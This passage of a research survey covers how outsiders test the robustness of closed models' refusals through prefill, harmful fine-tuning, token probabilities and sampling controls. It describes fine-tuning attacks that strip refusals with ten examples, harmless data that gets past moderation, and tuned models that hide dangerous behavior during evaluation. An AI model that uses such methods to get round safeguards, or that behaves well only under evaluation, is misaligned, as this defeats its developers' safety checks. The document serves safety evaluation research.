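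Two laboratories could therefore run the same script on the same model but conduct different experiments. In one, the model would receive an altered history together with its original reasoning. In the other, the request would fail or the reasoning would be missing. Published full-turn results on these models should state the account's creation date and the provider, which nobody needed to report a year earlier.

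Invented assistant turns without thinking blocks still appear to work. Anthropic's documentation allows another company's model to take a turn in a conversation. That turn is added at the end as ordinary text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. The API therefore accepts assistant messages that Claude did not write. A conversation that the tester has invented entirely has no thinking blocks, so the check has nothing to compare. Anthropic does not explicitly permit wholly invented histories and could add a rule against them, but its published rules do not exclude them.

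An invented message invalidates every genuine thinking block that follows it, so all the blocks stay valid only if the message comes after the last one. Rewinding should leave the remaining blocks valid, because cutting off the end of a conversation changes nothing before them.

Even where an invented turn works, it imitates a real one less well than it used to. A real earlier answer from a reasoning model usually comes with an encrypted block of reasoning, which a tester cannot forge. The UK AI Security Institute could include reasoning in its records of sabotage because it had privileged access. Outsiders can supply only the visible words, and it is unknown whether Claude is less likely to treat a turn as its own when the reasoning is missing. If it is, outside tests will understate how readily the model continues its own bad behavior.

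Dropping the thinking blocks also makes the results harder to interpret. If a tester edits one earlier answer in a real conversation and lets the API remove the reasoning that no longer matches, a rise in harmful behavior could come from either the edit or the lost reasoning. To separate the two, the tester can run three versions: the unedited conversation with its thinking blocks, the unedited conversation without them, and the edited conversation without them. The difference between the first two gives the effect of the missing reasoning, and the difference between the last two gives the effect of the edit.

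## Fine-tuning a closed model under the developer's moderation

Unlike prefill, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it tests whether refusals survive further training, which is partly separate from what prefill tests. Fine-tuning a closed model requires a fine-tuning API, which trains a private copy of the model on example conversations that the customer uploads. OpenAI launched a self-serve version for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and reported that, by April 2024, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. OpenAI has been closing the service in stages since May 2026.

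### How much training it takes to remove refusals

Each uploaded example contains instructions $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the model should learn to give. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual method, looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights $\theta$ that makes the $m$ supplied answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\ln p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

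When the supplied answers comply with harmful requests, the model becomes less likely to refuse, and usually not only on the requests in the training data. Testers can therefore measure depth in the weights by how much training it takes before refusals disappear. Let $A(n)$ be the attack success rate after training on $n$ harmful examples with all other settings fixed, and let $\tau$ be a level that the tester chooses, such as 80%. The yardstick is

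$$n_\tau = \min\{\, n : A(n) \ge \tau \,\}$$

A higher $n_\tau$ means that refusals are harder to remove. A single successful run sets an upper limit on $n_\tau$. For example, if 10 examples bring the rate to 89%, then $n_{80\%}$ is at most 10. An unsuccessful run is much weaker evidence for a lower limit, because other examples, or more passes over the same ones, might have worked.

Researchers also count training steps or dollars. A step is one update of the weights. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes over them (epochs), divided by the batch size (the number of examples used in each update). For instance, training on ten examples for five passes with a batch size of ten takes five steps. Steps are the closest measure of what happens inside the model, but a single step can change the weights a little or a lot depending on the learning rate, a setting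 that a closed service may not reveal. The dollar cost indicates how easily an outsider could do the same thing, but it is a poor measure of the model's own robustness, since a developer that halves its prices makes refusals cheaper to remove without changing the model.

The service can also limit how precisely testers can measure the number of examples needed to remove a model's refusals. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, so a model whose refusals would disappear after 3 examples would get the same result as one whose refusals would disappear after 10.

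For a milder test, the tester can fine-tune the model on harmless data, such as ordinary questions and answers, and report how far the attack success rate rises after a fixed amount of training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found in two open models that such data can also weaken safety. For closed models, this version has a practical advantage because a service that screens uploads has little reason to reject the data.

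### The 2023 studies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

Soon after OpenAI opened its service, Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran both kinds of test on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They gave each model the 330 instructions later known as HEx-PHI, 30 in each of 11 categories of prohibited use, and kept these instructions out of the training data. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after training. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of harmless instructions and answers.

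| Training data | Passes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training.

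Fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from nearly always refusing harmful requests to nearly always complying. At a threshold of 80%, $n_\tau$ was at most 10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 11 and 50 for Llama, so the closed model's safety looks shallower.

I would not lean on that comparison, a careful reader might say, and the same study gives the reason.

 

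Qi and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for Llama, while OpenAI chose them for GPT-3.5 Turbo and let customers set only the number of passes over the training data. With a different set of ten examples, which model looked more robust depended on the number of passes. After three passes, the rate of harmful responses was 7.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 54.2% for Llama; after ten, it was 87.3% and 68.2%.

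Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, extended the test to GPT-4, which the public could not yet fine-tune. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's judgments of answers.) Working with OpenAI, they trained the model on 340 examples. On 59 requests that broke OpenAI's usage rules, the share of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9%, or from 4 requests to 56. One author labeled the answers without knowing which model had written them, and counted partly harmful answers as harmful. Three of the four requests that the original GPT-4 answered were borderline violations, so its real starting rate may have been lower. Training on smaller random portions of the data, down to about 30 examples, also brought the rate close to 100%, though more of the answers were only partly harmful.

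The tuned GPT-4 scored within about 3 percentage points of the original on five standard benchmarks, so the training had reduced refusals without much loss of general ability. The 59 test requests came from the same pool as the training data. When the researchers tried 16 more complex requests, the tuned model at first refused 6.

Dollar cost is a poor measure of depth, as this study's estimate of under $245 shows. About $180 of that was for writing and checking the examples, and about $63 was for training. Zhan and colleagues had to assume the training price because OpenAI had not published one. The same training on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost about $2.

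Moderation was light at the time. OpenAI's data screen flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in the GPT-3.5 study, although GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all of them the highest harmfulness score. The researchers told OpenAI about both studies, and after the GPT-4 study it began to filter some harmful inputs. The 2023 figures therefore probably reflect the models alone more closely than later results do. In a policy brief on the GPT-3.5 study, Stanford HAI concluded that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

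### How a commercial service handles a job

Developers have since added controls at every stage of a fine-tuning job. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists filters on the training data, changes to the training, tests of the tuned model and moderation when customers use it. Each control affects what an outsider can measure.

*Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, screens customers' training data. Before training starts, software checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. Customers cannot change the severity thresholds.

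When the developer's moderation rejects a fine-tuning job, there is no tuned model to measure, and the rejection shows only that the data failed the screen. Suppose a laboratory submits ten datasets, the service rejects eight, and the two resulting models give harmful answers to 10% and 20% of requests. The average of 15% covers only data mild enough to pass. Counting the rejections as zeros lowers the average to 3%, but this attributes the screen's effect to the model. If all eight rejected datasets would have removed refusals completely, the average would be 83%. The laboratory can't determine from this experiment where the true average falls between 3% and 83%.

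Fine-tuning can make a closed model much more harmful even when the developer moderates the training data. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), OpenAI's filter blocked the harmful datasets for GPT-4, but fine-tuning on harmless datasets that the filter accepted raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a five-point scale.

Screening also differs between models from the same developer. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI refused a file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o but accepted it for GPT-3.5. The customer describes the content as harmless. A study comparing the three models on this file would have a result only for GPT-3.5.

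The service then trains the model, and the customer sees little of this step. Google is relatively open about its service. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can set the number of passes over the training data, a multiplier on the learning rate and the size of the adapter, a small set of additional weights that the service trains while the original ones stay fixed. A small adapter or a low learning rate can leave refusals intact simply because the model has hardly changed.

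A developer can also mix safety examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests, into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 91.8% of the time. Adding 10 safety examples lowered the rate to 72.1%, adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and adding 100 lowered it to 23.0%. When the customer's data was the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. If OpenAI had added the 100 safety examples without telling anyone, an outsider would have measured 23.0% and concluded that the model was fairly robust to harmful training.

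After training, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, illicit advice and self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft tests the tuned model by having software hold a simulated conversation with it, and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model.

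A block after training is more informative than a rejected upload, because the tester learns that the trained model exceeded a limit, though not by how much. The usual mistake would be to leave blocked runs out of the results, which makes the average harmful-answer rate too low. Suppose five runs on the same data produce models with harmful-answer rates of 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 30%, and the service blocks every model above 15%. The three released models average about 8%, while all five average 15%. Studies should report how many jobs the service blocked alongside the rates for the models it released.

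A fine-tuned model that passes the check may still be unsafe. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* points out that a model can behave well in evaluation and reveal dangerous capabilities only under conditions known to the person who trained it.

The checks also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had passed the checks, but a later job with the same data, seed and settings failed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and new jobs should work. The model's name had not changed, so a published result that lists the model and data but not the date may be impossible to reproduce.

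Once the tuned model is available, safeguard classifiers can still block requests or answers, as they can on ordinary API calls.

A tuned model that still refuses may therefore have robust refusals, may have had too little effective training, or may have a filter in front of it. Testers can partly separate these explanations. To detect weak training, they can include a harmless new habit in the data, such as a fixed layout for weather reports, and check whether the model has learned it. If it hasn't, its refusals aren't evidence that they are robust. To look for a filter, testers can train several copies to write in very different styles. Refusals that arrive with an error code, or in identical wording from every copy, probably come from a separate system.

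Safety examples that the developer mixed into the customer's data are harder to detect. They change the weights just as the customer's data does, so the model can learn the harmless habit and refuse in its own words even when its refusals come from the added examples. The result then describes the developer's training service, and the depth of the original model's safety training remains unknown.

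### A test of GPT-4o mini

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at the National Research Council Canada ran into several of these problems in a single experiment. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examines how much the safety scores of fine-tuned models vary by chance. They worked mainly with two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and repeated part of the study on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

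The training datasets were Dolly and a random part of Alpaca, each with 14,624 instructions and answers and no safety-related questions. The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. A version of Mistral-7B trained on human labels judged whether each answer gave substantial help with the request, and the harmfulness score was the share of answers that did.

OpenAI offered "supervised fine-tuning" through its interface without describing the method. The researchers could set the random seed and the batch size. They used the maximum batch size, 32, and trained for five passes (2,285 steps). OpenAI kept only the last three checkpoints, so the researchers could measure the model before training and after passes 3, 4 and 5, but not early in training, when the 2023 results suggest much of the change can happen.

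Fraser and colleagues measured two sources of chance variation separately. They tested one Dolly model and one Alpaca model five times each at a temperature of 0.7, where answers vary from run to run, to see how much the score changes when the model stays the same. They also trained five Alpaca models with different seeds and tested them at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, to see how much the score changes when the training is repeated. They ran this comparison across seeds only on Alpaca. Dolly's texts are longer, so a Dolly model cost $37.95 to train, or about $190 for five, compared with $17.42 for an Alpaca model.

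Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score of the open models in every case, whereas it lowered the score of GPT-4o mini. After four passes over Dolly, Llama's score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed alone. The GPT-4o mini models fine-tuned on Dolly and Alpaca both scored below the original in the repeated tests. The five Alpaca models were also safer than the original on average, though their scores varied widely at both temperatures.

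Fraser and colleagues wrote that they could say little about the direct effect of fine-tuning on GPT-4o mini. The model appeared safer after harmless training, but they suspected that OpenAI was applying extra safety measures during training or when the model answered. OpenAI's log showed one such measure, a check of the new model against its usage policies, which took about 13 minutes before the model became available.

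That evaluation can't be the whole explanation, because approving a model doesn't change its answers. Safety examples in the training, a filter on the answers, or the training data itself could also lower the score. When the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly questions, its safety improved slightly after one pass, then declined. But the GPT-4o mini experiment used Dolly's original answers, which people wrote, so the training data seems a less likely explanation there.

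On the hate-speech requests, the tuned GPT-4o mini models refused more often than the open models, but some of their answers contained threats and sexual insults that the researchers had not seen from the original model. The training had evidently changed the model's behavior in a way that a refusal rate would not measure, and any filter on its output had let those answers through.

Partway through the test, OpenAI warned the researchers that its monitoring had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten SORRY-Bench requests ask the model to promote political beliefs. The researchers could not resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those ten requests and used the remaining 430 for the comparison across seeds.

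The 2023 study used the same two datasets on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found increases of 26.3 and 19.4 percentage points. The reversal may not reflect progress in OpenAI's safety training, because the model, the fine-tuning service, the test requests, the judge and the number of passes all changed between the studies. Of these, only the change of model is relevant to alignment depth.

In research from 2025, the attack success rate on the larger GPT-4o ranged from about 1% to 57%, depending on the training data. A low rate from one dataset is therefore weak evidence that $n_\tau$ is high.

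### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to start one. On July 2, the company extended this restriction to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI gives no reason in its deprecation notice.

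The July rule is awkward for research because a laboratory may train a few models for a paper, measure them and leave them idle. After 60 days, it could no longer repeat the experiment. A business that has built a tuned model into a product is less affected because it uses the model every day.

OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, and customers will lose access to any models tuned from them on the same day. A model tuned on the last day that training is allowed would therefore be available for about a week. The recommended replacement for all four is GPT-6 Luna.

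OpenAI offered few models for fine-tuning even before the closure. By June 2026, its guide to supervised fine-tuning listed only three GPT-4.1 models. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a program that grades the model's attempts instead of a set of correct answers. This method worked only with o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, and customers in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that o4-mini already had a shutdown date in 2026.

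### What outsiders can still fine-tune

Google is now the main developer that lets outsiders fine-tune its recent closed models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for three older Gemini 3 models on October 19, 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, eleven weeks after that model's general release. The launch notes for the Gemini 4 models list many features but not fine-tuning.

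Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers Amazon's own Nova models and some from other developers. Its most recent closed model that can be fine-tuned is Nova 2 Lite, which Amazon introduced with fine-tuning support in December 2025 (AWS, *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). Bedrock also lists several Llama models, but researchers can download their weights and study them more directly elsewhere. As of July 30, 2026, the only Anthropic model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

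Microsoft still lets customers fine-tune some OpenAI models. In February 2026, davevoutila (2026) said in the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could continue training both models. Fraser and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o mini, so a laboratory with an existing account might be able to repeat their experiment, though under Microsoft's checks instead of OpenAI's. In May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, meaning customers need approval.

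| Where | Closed models open to fine-tuning | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Current customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement only | Approved customers |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite | Cloud customers |
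| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite and older Nova models; Claude 3 Haiku | Cloud customers |

The newest leading models are missing from these lists: OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Google's Gemini 4 series and every Claude model after the Claude 3 generation. Outsiders have no public service they can use to measure how much training would remove refusals from one of these models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the closest available substitute, but it is a smaller, faster kind of model, and further evidence would be needed to show that a result for it also holds for Gemini 4.

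Reasoning also complicates tests of fine-tuned Gemini models. Google's supervised fine-tuning trains on final answers without the thinking that normally comes before them, and Google Cloud advises customers to turn thinking off or to its lowest level for tuned models. As with prefill, a tester who follows this advice should measure the original model at the same thinking setting.

Results from reinforcement fine-tuning need a separate measure because the model learns from its own attempts, and the grader can only favor some of them over others. If the model refuses every time, the grader has no compliant attempt to favor. The number of prompts used in this kind of training is therefore not comparable to the number of answers supplied in supervised fine-tuning, and the ten examples that were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo don't indicate how GPT-5 would respond to reinforcement fine-tuning.

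## Reading token probabilities

Prefill and fine-tuning tests disturb a model and then check whether it still refuses. Token probabilities can show how firmly a model refuses without disturbing it, because they measure how likely the model was to begin its answer differently. Few of the newest closed models return them. OpenAI withholds them for GPT-6 Astra, and Google has stopped returning them for its Gemini 3 models.

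### Log-probabilities and truncated lists

APIs report a token's probability as its natural logarithm, the log-probability:

$$\ell_k(v) = \ln \pi(v \mid x, y_{<k})$$

A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 100%, −0.7 means about 50%, −2.3 about 10% and −6.9 about 0.1%. Adding the log-probabilities of successive tokens gives the log-probability of the whole sequence. If the first three tokens of a refusal have log-probabilities of −0.05, −0.02 and −0.01, the model had a probability of $e^{-0.08}$, or about 92%, of opening with exactly those tokens.

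OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes two settings. One returns the log-probability of each token in the answer. The other adds the most likely tokens at each position, up to 20 of them, though the API sometimes returns fewer. A vocabulary can hold 100,000 tokens or more, so this leaves out nearly all of them. Researchers call this a top-k list, where k is the length of the list. Top-k sampling is a separate setting that limits which tokens the software can draw.

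### How close a refusal came to compliance

Suppose a tester sends the same harmful request to two models 100 times each, and both always refuse. The first model might have a 0.5% chance of beginning a compliant answer, and the second a chance of one in a million. The samples can't tell them apart, because even at 0.5% a run of 100 refusals happens about 61% of the time. First-token probabilities can, provided the list reaches far enough down. If $R$ is the set of tokens that open a refusal and $C$ the set that open a compliant answer, the margin between them is

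$$m = \ln \frac{\sum_{v \in R} \pi(v \mid x)}{\sum_{v \in C} \pi(v \mid x)}$$

The margin is about 5.3 for the first model and 13.8 for the second. A model with a margin of zero would be equally likely to start either way.

The list can also reveal an opening that sampling would rarely produce. A compliant first token with a log-probability of −6.9 has a probability $p$ of about 0.1%. To see it at least once with 95% confidence, a tester needs

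$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx 3{,}000$$

samples. One call may reveal the same token if it is on the returned list. A chance of 0.1% is not negligible for a large service, since a million such requests would produce about 1,000 compliant openings.

If no compliant token is on the list, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on the chance of a compliant opening. Suppose all 20 listed tokens open refusals, their probabilities add up to 99.7%, and the least likely of them has a probability of 0.02%. No unlisted token can then be more likely than 0.02%. But a model can start to comply in many ways, so the total chance of a compliant opening could still be as high as 0.3%.

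The weakest step is sorting tokens into refusals and compliance. "I" can open both "I cannot help with that" and "I can explain". If the sampled answer begins with "I", the list at the second position shows how the probability splits between "cannot" and "can". The second position doesn't help with a word like "Here", which can introduce either harmful instructions or safe advice. The tester has to sample and read some answers to find out what usually follows each opening.

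### What lies off the sampled path

Because the lists cover only the answer that the model actually wrote, a refusal leaves the tester without the second factor in

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x)\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, v)$$

where the sum runs over possible first tokens. The list gives $\pi(v \mid x)$ for up to 20 of them. Alignment depth concerns $P(\text{harm} \mid x, v)$, the chance that the answer turns out harmful after it has opened with $v$. Suppose two models each give a compliant first token a probability of 0.1%. After it, one produces a harmful answer half the time, while the other usually returns to a refusal and does so one time in twenty. Their rates of harm through this opening are 0.05% and 0.005%, but their first-token lists could be identical.

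A tester could in principle estimate the second factor by sampling, but the compliant opening appears in only about 1 in 1,000 answers, so collecting 100 examples would take about 100,000 requests. With prefill, the tester could supply the opening directly and, after each further token, read the probability that the model returns to refusing. This would be much finer than a judge's verdict on the finished answer. But the Claude models that still accept partial-turn prefill come from 2025, and Anthropic's API did not return token probabilities that year.

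Truncation also hides much of the effect of good safety training. The staged training of Kumar and colleagues made unsafe tokens 8,000 times less likely on average. A reduction of that size would take a token from 50% to about 0.006%, which could easily put it below twentieth place. Even with a complete list, calculating the divergence from the base model would also require the base model's probabilities.

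Reasoning models pose a further problem because the first-token probability depends on the chain of thought before it, as the results of Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest. Suppose one chain in 50 leads to compliance and each chain fully determines whether the model complies. The model would comply 2% of the time, yet 49 calls out of 50 would show a near-certain refusal. The tester would have to go back to counting samples to estimate the compliance rate, so withholding probabilities while a model reasons hinders safety research less than it might seem.

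The probabilities an API reports may differ from those used to draw tokens. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asserts that OpenAI calculates the reported values separately, in a way that hides special tokens and masks the values of drawn tokens that rank below the top 20. The user offers no evidence, but testers can check whether the two sets of probabilities match by running a harmless prompt many times. If the API reports 30% for a token, it should appear in about 300 of 1,000 samples, give or take 28.

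### Studies of refusal strength and rare failures

Few published studies have used the probabilities from a commercial API to measure how strongly a closed model refuses. The clearest designs come from open models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, needed a quick substitute for generating and judging full answers. They added up the probabilities of the first tokens that typically open a model's refusals and took the log-odds:

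$$\ln \frac{P_R}{1 - P_R}, \qquad P_R = \sum_{v \in R} \pi(v \mid x)$$

For most of their models, $R$ contained only the token "I". The score separated harmful from harmless instructions well enough for them to use it as a filter. A top-20 list would usually be enough to calculate the score, because refusal openings rank near the top when a model tends to refuse. Unlike the margin above, this score counts every other opening as compliance, so it would misread a polite refusal that doesn't start with "I".

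*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found a drop in refusal openings after harmful fine-tuning. A customer could detect a drop that large from a truncated list of token probabilities. Smaller changes among unlikely openings would be much harder to see, and they matter more for a model that nearly always refuses.

The work most relevant to rare failures in closed models comes from a developer with access to its own systems. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere estimated the probability that each of many requests would produce a given harmful behavior. The highest probability in a batch rose predictably with the size of the batch, so they could forecast it for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. When the behavior was producing one particular text, they could calculate its probability from the token probabilities,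 without waiting for the model to write it.

Current chat APIs give probabilities only for text that the model generates, so an outsider can't use them to get probabilities for text they supply. OpenAI's older Completions interface could do this with some GPT-3 models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page, that interface doesn't work with the newer model.

### Why developers restrict probabilities

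In 2024, two research groups showed that probability outputs can leak details of the model behind an API. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, by a matrix $W$ to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The probabilities are computed from these scores, $z = Wh$. Since $d$ is usually a few thousand and the vocabulary is much larger, the scores can vary in only $d$ independent ways. Someone who collects enough outputs can therefore work out $d$ and learn a good deal about $W$.

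*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered this last layer for two older OpenAI models for under $20. It also found the exact value of $d$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated that $d$ was about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It argued that the leak was partly useful because the same traces could help customers notice when a developer has changed a model.

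The leak probably does not fully explain today's restrictions, since both companies kept offering log-probabilities for some later models after changing their APIs. Competitors could use the lists to train imitations, because 20 weighted alternatives carry more information than one chosen word. The lists could also help attackers get past a model's refusals by showing whether an attempt came closer, even when the visible answer is still a refusal.

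OpenAI's guides give the rules without explaining them. Google has given a reason in one case, for its newer Interactions API. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked on Google's developer forum why this API had no logprobs setting. According to a reply, the omission was intentional, and Google had simplified the interface to return a single best answer.

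### Access at OpenAI

OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface in December 2023, for models that did not reason before answering. Its first reasoning models did not return them. GPT-5.2 does, but only when reasoning effort is set to "none", its default, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. GPT-5.1 also rejects requests for log-probabilities at any other effort setting, and the original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reject them at every setting. A forum user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, which covers models up to GPT-5.2, shows that the specialized "pro" and coding versions also had no "none" setting.

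Access in practice was narrower than the rules suggested. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested four models with reasoning off. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned lists of up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced server errors when the user asked for two or more. A list of one is almost useless for measuring a margin, because for a harmful request it will usually contain only the start of a refusal. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In the tests, one form of request also succeeded but returned no probabilities.

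EvoLink's *GPT All-Model API*, a reseller's documentation, lists no support for log-probabilities at any effort setting for GPT-5.5 or the GPT-5.6 family. This may reflect EvoLink's own system, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* still requires customers to switch reasoning off (effort "none") to get log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never return them because their lowest effort setting is "low". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have the "none" setting. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

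A refusal margin for GPT-6 therefore comes from one of the less capable models with its reasoning switched off. GPT-6.1 Terra's default effort is "medium", so customers get the tested configuration only if they change that setting. A tester can measure the effect of this difference by comparing sampled refusal rates with reasoning off and at the default effort. If the rates differ clearly, the margin describes only the version without reasoning.

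### Access at Google, Anthropic and xAI

Google's customers have had less warning of changes. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of an early version hit a daily limit after three calls. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin found that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected the logprobs setting when called through software written for OpenAI's API. Users in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that requests for log-probabilities on Gemini 2.5 began to fail in Google's developer API around October 24, 2025. The requests still worked through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for the same models.

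Vertex AI also used to return log-probabilities for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, but users report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that it suddenly began rejecting the requests. J_Kvt later asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a fault. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended.

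J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On September 18, 2026, however, Google (2026) limited the 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. A new laboratory therefore can't repeat a probability study on Gemini 2.5, although Google hasn't announced an end date for it. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, but its API changelog doesn't mention log-probabilities for that model. Support seems unlikely because Google removed them from the 3.X models, but a single harmless request would show whether Argon returns them.

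Anthropic's API had no setting for token probabilities as of 2025. xAI's API reference listed one for its Grok models that year, though it may not work on every model. It is unconfirmed whether either company has changed this for its 2026 models.

| Models | Log-probabilities in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
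| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 family | Not available, according to EvoLink |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off; users reported errors with longer lists on GPT-5.2 |
| Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3 series | Not available, according to a forum reply |
| Gemini 2.5 | Reported for 2.5 Flash in mid-2026; existing users only since September |
| Claude | No setting as of 2025; newer models unconfirmed |
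| Grok | Setting listed in 2025; newer models unconfirmed |

Upgrades can also end a series of measurements. A laboratory that tracks refusal margins on GPT-6 Sol can't continue the series on GPT-6.1 Sol, because the newer model always reasons.

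## Sampling controls, reasoning effort and repeated queries

A tester who can't read a model's token probabilities can still find unlikely openings to its answers by sampling many of them. Sampling controls make those openings more common, so the tester needs fewer tries. Repeating a request at the default settings is slower but works on any API. Many of the newest closed models don't offer sampling controls, which leaves testers with repeated requests and an effort setting that changes how much the model reasons.

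### Temperature, top-p and top-k

Token probabilities come from the scores, or logits, that a language model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary. The software first divides each logit $z_v$ by the temperature $T$:

$$\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<k}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T=1$, the software samples tokens from the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favors the most likely tokens, and near zero the software always picks the top one (greedy decoding). A higher temperature evens out the probabilities.

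Suppose an answer can open with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 4. At temperature $T$, the chance of complying is then $1/(1+e^{4/T})$, which is about 0.03% at $T=0.5$, 1.8% at $T=1$ and 12% at $T=2$.

Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens (this $k$ is unrelated to the number of tokens supplied in a prefill test). Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

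Both controls can completely hide a weakness. At a temperature of 1, the refusal token in the example has a probability of 98.2%. Setting top-p to 0.95 leaves only that token available for sampling, so the chance of complying drops from 1.8% to zero. If the software applies the temperature first, raising it to about 1.36 pushes the refusal token below 95% and makes the compliant token available again. The measured compliance rate would jump from zero to 5% at that point, without a corresponding jump in the model.

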